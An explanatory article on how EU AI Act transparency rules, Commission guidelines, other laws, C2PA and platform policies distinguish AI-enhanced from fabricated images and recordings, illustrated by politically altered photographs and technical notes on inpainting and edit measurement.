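# How laws, technical standards and platforms separate enhanced media from fabricated media

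## How pictures and recordings are altered, and which rules define it

AI-altered pictures and recordings usually begin with something real. Someone removes a passer-by from a holiday photograph, cleans the hiss from an interview or swaps a grey sky for a blue one, and the rest of the file still comes from the camera or microphone. Changing some part or property of existing material in this way is a partial edit. Governments, standards bodies and online platforms now have rules for partial edits, and each set of rules has to separate enhancement, which makes existing content clearer or better looking without changing what it shows, from fabrication, which makes the content show something that was not there or did not happen. The rules differ in where they draw this line and in the consequences for crossing it.

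On 22 January 2026 Kristi Noem, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photograph of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong looking calm while under arrest in Minnesota. About half an hour later the White House posted an altered version on X, with no notice of the change. AFP's *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) describes Levy Armstrong in the altered version as sobbing, with her mouth open and her forehead wrinkled. At first nobody could tell whether the editor had used AI or ordinary photo software. An initial check by The Intercept (2026) with SynthID, Google's system for finding hidden markers in AI output, pointed to Google's AI tools. Her lawyer, who was at the arrest, said Levy Armstrong had not cried.

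The arrest in the second picture took place, the officer and the handcuffs are real, and nearly all of the picture shows the original scene. But the woman's expression, which tells a viewer how she met her arrest, is false. The White House replied to critics that "the memes will continue", which treats the picture as a joke that nobody would take for a record. But Huamani (2026) reported in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* that David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell, found its purpose "much more ambiguous" than that of the administration's earlier cartoonish images.

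The same kind of edit can flatter. In September 2026 Donald Trump shared an image of Xi Jinping's arrival in Washington that appears to have been altered with AI, according to AFP's *Trump's photo of Xi greeting carries signs of AI*. Live pictures showed Trump grimacing as a military aircraft flew over. In the version he posted he looks stoic, a change that would pass for retouching in a portrait studio. Experts assume that AI was used, according to n-tv's *Trump soll Staatsbesuchs-Foto mit KI manipuliert haben* (2026).

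### Kinds of partial edit

The mildest edits adjust brightness, colour or noise across the whole image, and every digital photograph undergoes them. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (Meding and Sorge, 2024) describes how this happens inside the camera. Most sensors record only one of three colours at each point, so the camera calculates the other two from neighbouring points. It then fills in faulty pixels, smooths out random speckle (sometimes losing real detail), corrects the distortion and dark corners caused by the lens, and shifts the colours towards what a human eye would have seen in that light. The photographer may be unaware of any of this. A definition that used the unprocessed photograph as its baseline would therefore start from an image no viewer ever sees. Sound engineers make comparable adjustments when they even out the volume of a recording or remove background hum.

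Local replacement replaces one region of a real scene with newly made content. Photographers have long used it to hide sensor dust, marking each spot by hand. Programs such as Luminar Neo now find and remove dust spots and power lines automatically. Removing a bystander is much the same operation as removing a speck of dust. Extension adds background beyond the edges of the frame, as Photoshop can do. It leaves every original pixel unchanged but shows things the camera did not record. AI upscaling, which enlarges or sharpens a poor image, can also change what the picture shows, because the model supplies detail that the original lacks.

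Some tools edit faces and bodies. Luminar Neo has a slider that slims a person's torso, and Google's Best Take swaps faces in a group photograph for better ones from other shots in the same series. Every face in a Best Take picture can be a genuine photograph of that person, yet the group may never have looked that way at any one moment. Some edits are unwelcome to the person pictured. Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare skin condition, discovered that AI editing had smoothed away its signs in a workplace photograph, according to Tech Times' *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026), and tests by BBC Wales found that several AI tools removed visible differences from people's pictures.

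An editor can also replace speech in video and audio, whether to dub a consenting actor into Spanish or to fabricate a confession. Software imitates the speaker's voice from a sample and generates words the speaker never said. In video, a lip-sync model then redraws the mouth frame by frame to match the new sound, while the room, the clothes and most of the face stay as they were in the original footage.

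Classifying edits by type does not show how serious they are, and researchers who build collections of altered images classify them differently. *ManipShield* (2025) sorts edits into twelve types and puts changes to facial expression in a "visual" group with changes to colour and material, separate from the "semantic" group for adding and removing objects. It would therefore put Levy Armstrong's tears in the same group as a recoloured jacket. *Multiverse Through Deepfakes* (2025) groups edits by their target and puts altered expressions with altered identities.

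### How a model fills a masked region

AI editors commonly replace part of a picture by inpainting. The user paints over the part to change, and the software stores the selection as a mask, which has a 1 at every point that may change and a 0 everywhere else. The marked region starts as random noise, like television static. A model trained on a very large number of pictures then helps remove the noise in small steps. At each step, the model estimates the finished image from the half-finished region, the surrounding picture and any written instruction, and the software moves the region a short way towards that estimate.

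Xu, Yong and colleagues (2026), in *MaskFlow*, use fifty such steps. They write a partly noisy picture as

x_σ = (1 − σ)·x₀ + σ·ε

where x₀ is the finished picture, ε is pure noise, and σ falls from 1 (all noise) to 0 (none). The model estimates ε − x₀, the direction that leads from picture to noise, and the software steps the opposite way. Outside the mask, MaskFlow replaces σ with σ to the power 1.5, which keeps the surroundings clearer than the region under repair. When the marked region is half noise, the surroundings are only about 35% noise, and the model has something to match. A new patch can still clash with the old picture at its border, so at every step MaskFlow also adjusts the patch until its colours and textures run smoothly into what surrounds it.

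This procedure does not recover what was behind a removed object. If an editor erases a man standing in front of a door, the model fills the gap using only its training and the wall on either side, so it may well paint an unbroken wall.

### Pasting back or regenerating the whole file

The model outputs a complete picture. The software can keep all of it, or cut out the new region and paste it into the otherwise unchanged original. *GDD* (2026), a collection of manipulated satellite and aerial images, contains "fully regenerated" images made the first way and spliced images made the second way.

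The two results can look alike and still differ everywhere outside the mask. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) trace the difference to how common inpainting models work. An encoder compresses the whole picture into a smaller set of numbers, the model edits those numbers, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. This process loses fine detail such as sensor noise, even in areas that the mask protects. In one of their examples, the mask covered a nose, but the area around the eye came out distorted. They attribute about 97% of the change in the background's fine detail to compression and decoding alone.

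An editor that works from a written instruction, without a mask, can more easily change parts of a picture that the user wanted to keep. If the user asks to make a jacket red, the model has to find the jacket while regenerating the entire picture. Xu and colleagues point out that such editors commonly compute over the whole image, so they may alter background that should stay the same. Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* that chat-based tools often regenerate the full image by default, which can alter identities, change the lighting, add grain and make the picture look more like a cartoon. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) describes a method that estimates the target area from the instruction and preserves the rest. The method reduced unintended changes in two leading editing models.

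Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *SR-Edit* that changes outside the target of an edit tend to be small and scattered, while the intended change forms one coherent patch. A regenerated photograph is therefore often a close copy of the original, but the exceptions can matter. PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026) relayed The Guardian's observation that Levy Armstrong's skin also appears darker in the White House version. Regeneration could do that by accident or an editor could do it on purpose, and the picture alone does not show which.

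Knowing which model was used is also not enough to tell which method produced a file. Pandolfini and colleagues list Adobe's Firefly among the regenerating methods, whereas Nebioglu and colleagues list Photoshop's Generative Fill, which Adobe built on Firefly, among the tools that can restore the original background. Both can be right, because software can restore the background in a separate step after the model has finished.

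### Measuring how much has changed

Suppose a mask covers 4% of a photograph, roughly the median in the collection of Nebioglu and colleagues. If the software pastes the new region into the original, about 4% of the pixels are new. If it delivers the regenerated file, almost all the pixels may be new, although a person comparing either version with the original would point to the same spot. *GDD* avoids this difficulty by convention, recording only the targeted region as manipulated even when the whole image was regenerated.

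One remedy is to ignore small differences, but then the result depends on what counts as small. Wang and colleagues took edited pictures in which people had marked the area meant to change, and compared the average change per pixel inside and outside that area. The change inside was 2.32 times as large as the change outside. When they discarded faint differences as noise, the ratio for the same edits rose to 7.71.

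*EditAgent* (2026) describes an automated editing system that measures change in a way closer to human sight. The system counts a pixel as changed when its colour differs from the source by more than 8 on a standard scale of colour difference, and reports the changed pixels as a share of the frame; a small local edit might score 4.2%. It first blurs the pictures lightly so that compression noise is not counted. It skips this step for requests to sharpen an image or remove its noise, because blurring would hide those edits, so even this measure depends on knowing what the editor was trying to do.

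The size of the edited area is a poor guide to how much an edit changes a picture's meaning. *Multiverse Through Deepfakes* measures area by pixel differences and meaning by how a picture and its caption shift together. It finds the largest shifts in meaning among edits to objects on or around a person. *Semantic Manipulation Localization* (2026) argues that where to edit is more critical than how much to edit, which fits the arrest photograph well. The strength of the change inside the edited area is also a poor guide. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) pairs plausible edits with odd-looking ones whose average pixel change is almost identical (0.264 and 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1), and detection software has more trouble locating the plausible ones.

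### Five families of rule

People use "labelling" for several different things that a rule can bring about. A machine-readable mark is a signal in the file that software can read, such as signed metadata or an invisible watermark. A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear without a tool. A provenance record, which software can also read, shows what made the file and which edits followed, so it can hold far more than a statement that AI was involved. Liability means that a person or company may face a lawsuit, a fine or prosecution.

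In practice, a mark and a visible label can be separate. The hidden marker that SynthID looks for is a mark, which people scrolling past the arrest photograph could not see. The "digitally altered" notice that PetaPixel saw beneath the photograph was a visible label, and it came from X's Community Notes, which users write, rather than from the White House. A file can also carry a mark that its maker did not expect. Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026) reports that in November 2026 The New York Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027, because the program's new AI features can leave metadata that identifies a photograph as AI-generated, and the user may not notice.

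| Family | Who must act | What triggers the rule | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (binding law) | Providers, who make AI systems; deployers, who use them professionally | For providers, output that a system generates or manipulates, with exemptions for standard editing and minor alteration; for deployers, a deep fake | Machine-readable mark from the provider; visible label from the deployer |
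| China's deep synthesis and labelling rules (binding law) | Companies that offer generation or editing services, platforms that spread the results, users who post them | Use of generative algorithms to create or edit content, with stricter duties for significant alteration | Machine-readable mark and, in many cases, a visible label |
| US state laws (binding, different in each state) | Mostly people and campaigns that make or spread the media; in some states, makers of AI tools | Often materially deceptive media about a candidate near an election | Liability, which a visible label often averts; marks under some laws on AI tools |
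| C2PA (voluntary technical standard) | Companies that choose to adopt it | Creation or editing of a file in software that supports the standard | Signed provenance record |
| Platform policies (company rules) | Users and advertisers, under the terms of service | Realistic altered or generated content, as each platform defines it | Platform label; sometimes reduced reach or removal |

The table doesn't show how the rules differ in force. Meding and Sorge note that a company that breaches the EU Act's transparency duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That fine is for a missing mark or label, whereas many state laws impose liability for the deceptive picture itself. C2PA, the standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, has no penalties, and its record exists only where a company's software writes one. Jeremy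 Carrasco, who makes videos debunking AI fakes, told Huamani in January 2026 that he did not expect extensive adoption for at least another year.

Any trigger can be over-inclusive, covering harmless changes, or under-inclusive, missing misleading ones. A rule that applied to every use of generative AI would cover a photographer who used it to remove a dust spot, but would miss the tears added to Levy Armstrong's face if someone had painted them by hand. A rule based on the number of changed pixels would cover a night scene cleaned of noise but miss the tears, whatever tool had made them. A rule against generated faces would not cover a Best Take group portrait, in which each face came from a camera but the moment may never have occurred.

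## The EU exemption for standard editing and minor alteration

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that generate or manipulate images, audio, video or text. The system's maker, called the provider, must mark the output in a machine-readable way and give people a way to detect that it was artificially generated or manipulated. The duty does not apply where the system assists with standard editing, or where it does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. Another exception covers systems authorised by law for detecting or prosecuting crime, but it rarely matters for ordinary editing.

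The marking duty falls on the toolmaker, so it applies no matter who uses the tool. When someone retouches family photographs at home, the duty belongs to the company behind the app, not to the user. Professional users have a separate duty to visibly label deep fakes, which has its own test.

The Act leaves "standard editing" and "substantially alter" undefined. The fullest official interpretation is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), whose text dates from 20 July. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority. In its cover note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the Commission explained that formal adoption had to wait for the translations and that the guidelines would apply only once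 adopted. Its download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers 23 language versions, with only Romanian missing.

Providers may choose their marking technique and need not keep a full record of the content's origin and later changes. Some marks may therefore show only that AI generated or manipulated the file, and software reading such a mark cannot tell whether a face or a lamp post was replaced. This makes it more important where the threshold for marking is set.

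The Act requires only what is technically feasible. The paper *Transparency as Architecture* (March 2026) objected that it was unclear who decides what is feasible, by what standard and at what point in a system's life. In July the Commission addressed the question of the standard, saying that feasibility is objective, based on technology that is already available and independent of a particular provider's resources. In practice providers still make the first judgement, and national authorities or the Commission's AI Office can check it later.

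Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, thirteen days after the Commission settled the text of the guidelines. Systems that reached the market from that date had to comply immediately. The AI Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to add marks. That transition has ended, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. Providers need not mark anything their systems produced before 2 August. The maximum fine for small and medium-sized companies is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower. For other companies, it is whichever is higher.

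### Mixed content counts as synthetic

In point 59, the Commission says that an AI system manipulates content when it alters something that already exists, whether a camera photograph or an earlier AI image. The result counts as synthetic content even if it mixes AI output with human work or leaves most of the original in place.

Point 59 sets no minimum share of a file that must change before the provider has to mark it. If a model repaints 4% of a photograph and the repainting goes beyond the exceptions, the provider must mark the file, whether the software pasted the repainted patch back into the original or regenerated the whole file. Regulators therefore need not measure how much has changed, but the distinction between a retouched photograph and an invented one then depends almost entirely on the exceptions.

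### Two exceptions, one list of examples

The standard-editing exception concerns what the system does. In point 90, the Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution, for instance through small improvements to grammar, quality or format, and says that it "does not involve generating new content". Its purpose is to correct obvious errors or to fit the content to a layout, an accessibility rule or the customs of a trade. An edit goes beyond this when it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent".

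The minor-alteration exception depends on how much the output differs from the input. A system that generates something new can still qualify, as long as it does not substantially alter the material it received. Under point 91, an alteration is substantial if the system has manipulated the input or its semantics "significantly", which does little to clarify the threshold. The Commission calls for a case-by-case assessment that weighs the format, the type of media, the style, and any change that affects meaning, style or intent.

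The distinction matters for tools that fill gaps. Software that widens a photograph to fit a new frame adds pixels that no camera recorded. This is hard to describe as editing without new content, so it can only be exempt as a minor alteration. Yet the Commission gives a single list of examples for both exceptions without saying which exception each one illustrates, and its overview table merges the two.

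Many programs can both remove a speck of dust and insert a crowd. Under point 92, the exemption applies to each output separately. A provider must therefore mark an output with an inserted crowd even if most of the program's features are harmless, but it does not have to mark one where the program only removed dust.

Exempt edits to pictures and video include minor cropping, levelling a horizon, removing red-eye and lens dust, and sharpening or lightening for clarity. Exempt edits to sound include equalisation and noise removal that does not change the meaning. Spelling correction and transcription are also exempt, as are synthetic voices that let people with disabilities communicate.

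The edits that need a mark include replacing a face or substantially modifying it, producing realistic speech in a particular person's voice, and generating realistic video of events that did not happen. Changing someone's body shape or skin colour also needs a mark, and the Commission does not make this depend on whether the edit changes the content's meaning. Slimming a torso would therefore need a mark even in a holiday snapshot. The tears added to Nekima Levy Armstrong's face would probably count as a substantial facial modification. Changing Trump's grimace to a stoic look is less certain to count, because the answer depends more on how "substantial" is interpreted.

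### What changed between May and July

Several of these answers were different in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*. The Commission published the draft ten weeks earlier, on 8 May 2026, and invited comments until 3 June.

| Edit | Draft, May 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring or pixelating faces | Needs a mark | Exempt |
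| Deleting or obscuring a background | Needs a mark | Exempt |
| Turning black and white into colour | Needs a mark | Exempt, in both directions |
| Translating text | Needs a mark | Exempt |
| Adding or deleting objects | Needs a mark | Needs a mark if it changes meaning and substance; the item now names persons too |
| Extreme changes to light, colour or contrast | Needs a mark, with a grey sky made blue as an example | Needs a mark if it changes meaning, intent and messaging; the sky example is gone |
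| Composite images | Needs a mark | Needs a mark if it changes how people, objects, events or facts appear |
| Changing body shape or skin colour | Needs a mark | Needs a mark |
| Replacing or substantially modifying a face | Not listed | Needs a mark |
| Filling pixels for a new aspect ratio | Not listed | Exempt |

The Commission barely changed the definitions from the draft, which already contained the phrase "meaning, style or intent" and the test of significant manipulation. Within one summer, the same wording supported opposite answers on blurred faces and colourised photographs, so a provider cannot safely rely on the definition alone. It has to consult the list, which does not bind courts.

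In May the Commission mostly treated an edit as substantial if it added information to the file, as colouring an old photograph does, or removed it, as blurring a face does. By July the main question had become whether the edit changed what the picture conveys. That explains why removing an object now needs a mark only in some cases, and why the blue sky example disappeared. A bluer sky changes little in a family portrait but a great deal in a picture meant to show the weather.

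The change fits the Commission's aim of preventing deception, but it fits the wording of the Act less well. The Act exempts systems that do not substantially alter the input data "or the semantics thereof". On the most natural reading, neither the data nor the meaning may change substantially. A machine translation replaces every word while trying to keep the meaning, so on that reading it should need a mark, as it did in the draft. The Commission can reply that "substantially" should be read in light of the rule's purpose, and that a faithful translation alters nothing of substance. A court might accept that, but a provider that relies on the list is relying on the more generous of two possible readings.

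The July text also corrects an apparent slip in the draft, whose item on extreme colour changes covered adjustments made with "any editing software", although Article 50(2) applies only to AI systems. The final item drops those words. Other revisions loosen the text further. The draft exempted only "limited" sharpening, but the final text exempts sharpening for clarity, even though some AI sharpeners add detail that was not in the original.

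Summaries based on the draft guidelines can easily mislead readers. The law firm Covington lists translation, object removal and the colouring of black-and-white images as changes that need marking. This is a fair account of the draft, but under the final text it is wrong about translation and colouring and too strict on object removal. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), noted on 30 July that the final guidelines replace the May version.

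### Who asked for the changes

In 2025, the Commission asked respondents to a consultation to name systems that might fall under the standard-editing or minor-alteration exceptions, and systems whose position was in doubt. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2025) has posted the consultation form.

After the draft came out, EuroCommerce (2026), which represents retail and wholesale businesses, asked the Commission to preserve the editing exemptions in practice and to distinguish misleading content from ordinary commercial material that companies edit with AI for presentation, formatting, accessibility or localisation. In a letter dated 18 June, two weeks after the consultation closed, it warned of "indiscriminate labelling" that would make disclosures less useful to consumers and burden companies.

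The final text goes in the direction EuroCommerce wanted. Localisation includes translation, and shops routinely cut products out of their backgrounds. But the letter does not establish why the Commission changed its treatment of any particular edit. The Commission says only that comments on the draft informed the final guidelines, and points 89 to 92 give no reasons for individual changes. The change for blurred faces has an obvious reason unrelated to retail. Editors blur faces to protect children, witnesses and bystanders, and under the draft a newspaper that used an AI tool to do so would have received a file marked as manipulated.

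### Deleting a background and removing a person

The exemption for deleting backgrounds is unconditional, while removing a person requires a mark if it changes the meaning and substance of the picture. But people are often part of the background. Suppose a photograph shows a politician speaking to an almost empty hall. Software that deletes the background removes the empty seats, which may be the point of the picture, yet on a literal reading the provider does not have to mark the result. If the software removes a single heckler instead, the provider has to consider whether the meaning has changed.

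The draft avoided this inconsistency by requiring a mark in both cases, but that meant marking every product photograph on a plain white background.

The best defence of the July text is that viewers can see when a background has been deleted or blurred. A chair that a seller cuts out of a picture of a garage appears on plain white, and a caller's blurred living room is obviously blurred. The Commission lists these edits beside the pixelation of faces, which viewers also notice. But when a model removes a person, it fills the space with plausible wall or pavement, so viewers can't tell that someone is missing. On this reading, the picture of the politician on a white background is exempt, but the one with an invented full hall is not, because it is a composite that changes how an event appears.

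This reading of the list seems sensible, but it is less secure because the Commission has not written it down. The word "deleting" does not exclude tools that delete a background and fill the gap in the same step. The Commission may also expect most removals of strangers to be harmless, since its discussion of deep fakes gives the removal of a passer-by as an example of an edit that may be too insignificant to matter. However, that comment belongs to a different test.

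### Style as a trigger

A change of style can take an edit outside the exemption, but "minor stylistic polishing" of text is exempt only if it leaves the text's style and substance intact. The two statements are consistent because point 90 refers to material changes. The difference is one of degree, and the boundary may be hard to find.

The degree of change is a less useful test for pictures. Turning a colour portrait into black and white transforms its style, yet the Commission exempts the conversion. Colouring an old photograph goes further, since the model has to guess the colours. The Commission's strongest reply is that style is only one of several factors in the minor-alteration exception, and that colour conversion leaves the people and events as they were. The list of edits that need marking supports this, since it mentions style only once, in an item about rewriting text, and only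 together with structure and meaning. It remains unclear how the exception applies to a photograph that an AI tool has turned into a watercolour. The style has changed completely and few viewers would take the result for a camera image, but neither the list of exempt edits nor the list of edits that need marking mentions this case.

Edits to faces raise similar questions of degree. In *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, which is based on documents from before the final guidelines, Sekwenz (2026) argued that the question is whether AI materially changes the "communicative status" of content. Sekwenz thought borderline cases such as beauty filters, AI captions, background extension and face-swapping needed finer categories than real and fake. Under the July list, face replacement needs a mark, and the exemption for completing the edges of an image covers at least modest background extensions.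 Beauty filters remain open, because a provider must still decide when smoother skin or a narrower jaw becomes a substantial facial modification.

### Judging meaning before the picture has a use

The main difficulty is that toolmakers must judge whether an edit changes a picture's meaning without knowing how the picture will be used. Removing a man from the edge of a beach photograph is unimportant in a family album but critical if the photograph is used as evidence of who was there that day. The software makes the same edit in both cases, and the provider must design its marking system before the tool goes on sale.

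The distinction is hard to apply even for people who can see the finished post. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) turned the Commission's distinction into instructions for classifying social media posts. They revised the instructions several times because the guidelines often didn't settle how to classify the varied posts they found. Three of them then classified 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Pairs of coders judged 450 of these posts and agreed 79% to 98% of the time, depending on the question. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, ranged from 0.59 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement.

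Those figures cover several judgements, including whether a post was a deep fake, so they do not isolate judgements about where standard editing ends. The coders also had no original to compare with the post, and they counted manipulation by any technique, with or without AI. A provider's software has both the input and the output, so it can check whether a person has vanished or a face has changed, but not whether the change will matter to anyone.

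Defenders of the rule can answer that it does not require the provider to foresee every use. The provider can judge the change within the picture, and the professional who later publishes it must consider the audience and setting when deciding whether to add a visible label. The Act also allows providers to mark exempt edits. A cautious company could mark every removal of a person but not the removal of dust spots, and most viewers would not notice the invisible mark.

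This answer works within the Act's own division of labour, but an invisible mark added to a harmless edit as a precaution can still become a public label. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that all four platforms apply AI labels automatically, and that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube say they look for industry provenance signals, among other things. The New York Times's warning to its freelancers about Photoshop 2027 shows that publishers already worry about such signals.

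A mark that recorded what type of edit the AI made to existing content would reduce the problem. According to Sekwenz, the March 2026 draft of the code of practice that accompanies Article 50 encouraged providers to include this information. A platform could then treat "object removed" differently from "face replaced", and a newspaper could check the one edit that concerned it. Under the July guidelines, however, a full record of modifications is optional.

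## The EU definition of a deep fake

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers, the professional users of AI such as newspapers, shops and ministries, to tell viewers that AI generated or manipulated an image, recording or video if the result is a deep fake. The provider, the company that made the software, faces a different test. Viewers must be able to notice and understand the deployer's disclosure without any tool, so according to the European Commission a deployer cannot rely on the invisible mark that the provider put in the file.

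Article 3(60) defines a deep fake as a picture, sound recording or video that an AI system has generated or manipulated, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". In its July 2026 guidelines, the Commission divides this into four conditions that must all be met: resemblance, existence, a subject of one of the five listed kinds, and false appearance.

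The exceptions for standard editing and minor alteration apply to the marking duty but not to the labelling duty. Any exclusion of harmless retouching from the labelling duty must therefore come from the definition of a deep fake. The Commission bases this exclusion on the false-appearance condition, because some AI changes to existing content are, in its view, too insignificant to affect a viewer's judgement.

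### Resemblance and the word "existing"

Under Recital 134, in the Act's preamble, the resemblance should be "appreciable". The Commission takes this to mean that the content must be highly similar to its subject but need not be identical. The deployer has to compare the two objectively and consider how far the content reproduces the subject's distinctive features. Partial edits meet this standard almost automatically because most of the file still comes from a recording of the subject. For example, the altered arrest photograph resembles Nekima Levy Armstrong because most of it is still a photograph of her.

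The word "existing" has caused more trouble. On a strict reading, a generated street full of invented people would not be a deep fake, because neither the street nor the people exist. The original proposal already used the word, and *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an analysis of that proposal, found it hard to identify the harm the rule was meant to address. Convincing likenesses of real people could already trigger legal protection of personality, non-human "entities" needed no such protection, and EU law already banned most of the misleading commercial practices that the rule was likely to catch.

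Łabuz (2025), in *A Teleological Interpretation of the Definition of DeepFakes*, had the opposite worry, that a narrow reading would exclude synthetic media showing no identifiable person, place or event. He proposed interpreting the word according to the Act's purpose. The Commission reaches much the same result by including subjects that exist, "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". Depictions of dragons, elephants driving cars and people flying unaided fall outside the definition, provided they have no potential to mislead.

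This reading stretches the text by treating "existing" as something close to "realistic". The best argument for it is the word "events", which would cover few cases on a strict reading because people who fabricate an event usually show one that did not happen. A court could still prefer the ordinary meaning. The dispute matters less for partial edits than for wholly generated scenes. For example, an image of a real man with a gun added to his hand still shows an existing person, even though the gun may never have existed.

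The list of subjects excludes very little. According to the Commission, "persons" covers real people and invented human avatars, as well as voices, performances and expressions. It therefore includes Levy Armstrong's tears and Donald Trump's stoic look. "Objects" range from buildings to consumer goods, "entities" are animals and other living things, and "events" are realistic scenes that may combine all of these. In *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations*, Zolynski (2026) calls the definition very comprehensive and notes that it covers more than deepfakes of people.

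When Rijsbosch and colleagues applied the conditions to social media posts, they could not compare each post with a particular real subject, so they checked whether it imitated the look of a genuine recording. They expected that, for public posts, the false-appearance condition would normally hold whenever the other three did. On an open platform, the test therefore depends mostly on whether the material looks real, with exceptions such as a news item that openly discusses an AI-made clip.

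### Authentic and truthful

The "or" in "authentic or truthful" matters because content can be one without being the other. For the Commission, authenticity concerns whether content is what it purports to be in its source or in how it was made, for example whether a real person took part and behaved as shown. Truthfulness concerns whether what the content conveys is correct.

One of the Commission's examples is a video in which a realistic synthetic avatar of a chief executive congratulates the staff on the past year's results. The video is a deep fake even if every figure is right and the executive approved each word, because the executive never gave the speech. A cloned voice that reads a presenter's own script raises the same problem. The altered arrest photograph has the more serious fault of being untruthful, because it would make a viewer wrongly believe that Levy Armstrong wept.

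The distinction between authenticity and truthfulness is not entirely clear, because the Commission also puts "the accurate unfolding or course of an event" under authenticity, although accuracy sounds like a matter of truth. The overlap does not matter for a deployer, since falsely appearing either authentic or truthful is enough to meet this part of the definition. It matters more for viewers, who may take a label as a warning that the content is false. Staff would learn from a label on the chief executive's video that the speech is synthetic, but not whether the figures are correct.

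### Audience, intent and context

The Commission treats the assessment as objective, so a deployer who meant no harm can still have made a deep fake. The assessment covers the content as a whole, including how closely it resembles its subject, any message it carries, the setting in which it appears and what the audience expects there. High photorealism makes content more likely to be a deep fake but is not decisive.

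The deployer also cannot assume that viewers are reasonably alert. The chatbot disclosure rule in Article 50(1) uses the average person as its standard, but for deep fakes the Commission considers everyone who may foreseeably see the content, including children, elderly people and others with little experience of AI. It may be enough that the content would fool those groups. The deployer need not consider people who see it only because third parties spread it beyond the foreseeable audience, so a clip on a subscriber-only page does not have to be judged as though it were on the front page.

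The Commission's examples show how much the setting decides.

| Edit or scene | Deep fake? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a passer-by from the background | Often not | May be too insignificant to affect how viewers judge the picture; depends on context |
| Substantial AI editing of the background in a journalistic image | Probably | Goes beyond standard technical and editorial practice |
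| A real car in an advertisement, set in AI-generated surroundings | No | Only if the advertisement is unlikely to mislead about the car |
| A product image that looks better than the real product | Yes | Can mislead about appearance, characteristics or use |
| Unaltered film actors in front of an AI-generated prairie or ancient city | No | Audiences don't expect film backgrounds to be real |
| An actor made younger with AI in a film | Yes | Affects an essential element; lighter duty applies |
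| Volume levelling and noise reduction in a radio broadcast | No | Only if the words and the way of speaking stay the same |
| Two real footballers in front of a building that resembles a stadium | Yes | None given |

When an AI tool erases a man from the background of a street photograph, the effect of the edit depends on how the photograph is used. In a shoe advertisement, viewers don't rely on the background to learn who was in the street that day, and the Commission says that replacing or adjusting a background for clearly aesthetic purposes is likely to have only a minor effect. In a news report about that street, readers do treat the background as information, so a newspaper may have to label a photograph with the same edit.

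The guidelines are less definite about the press than this contrast implies. The Commission refers to "substantial" editing beyond "standard technical, editorial practices", and says that it "may" harm a reader's view of the picture. Erasing a single stranger might not be substantial. The reference to standard practices also doesn't settle whose practices count when newsrooms differ. A newspaper that forbids removing anything would presumably judge its own edits more harshly than a magazine that routinely tidies its street scenes.

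In advertising, the test is whether AI misrepresents the product itself. A shop can place a real jacket on an AI-generated beach without creating a deep fake, but if the tool also smooths the fabric so that the jacket looks better made than it is, the picture becomes one. This test is awkward to apply because sellers have always used lighting and colour to make goods more attractive, and the Commission lists colour correction in product advertisements among the changes with only a minor effect. The Commission also keeps the test separate from consumer law, so a picture could be a deep fake without being an unfair commercial practice.

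The footballers are harder to reconcile with the film actors, since both examples put real people in front of an invented or altered place. The difference is probably that cinema audiences know sets are artificial, while people who see a photograph of two well-known players outside a stadium may assume they met there. When a presenter walks through real mountains while an AI-altered background shows the glaciers retreating, the Commission does not count this as a deep fake, presumably because viewers understand it as an illustration. It does warn that inauthentic or untruthful scenes in documentaries are likely to count.

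Trump's altered picture of Xi Jinping's arrival probably needs a label if AI made the change, more because of the occasion than the edit. The edit replaced a grimace with a calm expression, which could count as one of the "cosmetic adjustments" that the Commission regards as often insignificant. But the picture records how two leaders behaved at an official welcome, and viewers with no reason to doubt it would take the expression as real.

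A drawback of the definition is that it depends on what audiences expect. As more advertisers and film-makers use AI, audiences will expect less authenticity from them, so less of what they publish will count as a deep fake. Taking inexperienced viewers into account counters this effect, because they are likely to be the last to lower their expectations.

### Google's Best Take

Before the guidelines were published, Meding and Sorge argued that the Act's concept of a deep fake is too open to interpretation. They found it unclear how a feature such as Google's Best Take, which swaps faces between shots of the same group, could qualify as an exception to the transparency duties.

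Read literally, the definition's four conditions seem to cover an ordinary family portrait that combines faces from shots taken seconds apart. The people exist, the likeness is nearly exact, and a viewer would wrongly think the image shows a single moment. Yet each face really did look that way a few seconds earlier or later, so the edit is far from fabricating a confession. Anyone who finds the literal reading absurd would need an exception for editing, which the labelling duty does not contain.

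Under the Commission's guidelines, families who use the feature at home are not deployers, so they need not label anything. A school photographer is a deployer, but could argue that getting thirty children to look at the camera is a cosmetic improvement that parents would hardly consider deceptive. If an official photographer uses the same function to replace a minister's scowl with a smile in a picture taken at the end of a tense summit, the published picture misrepresents how somebody behaved at a political event and probably needs a label.

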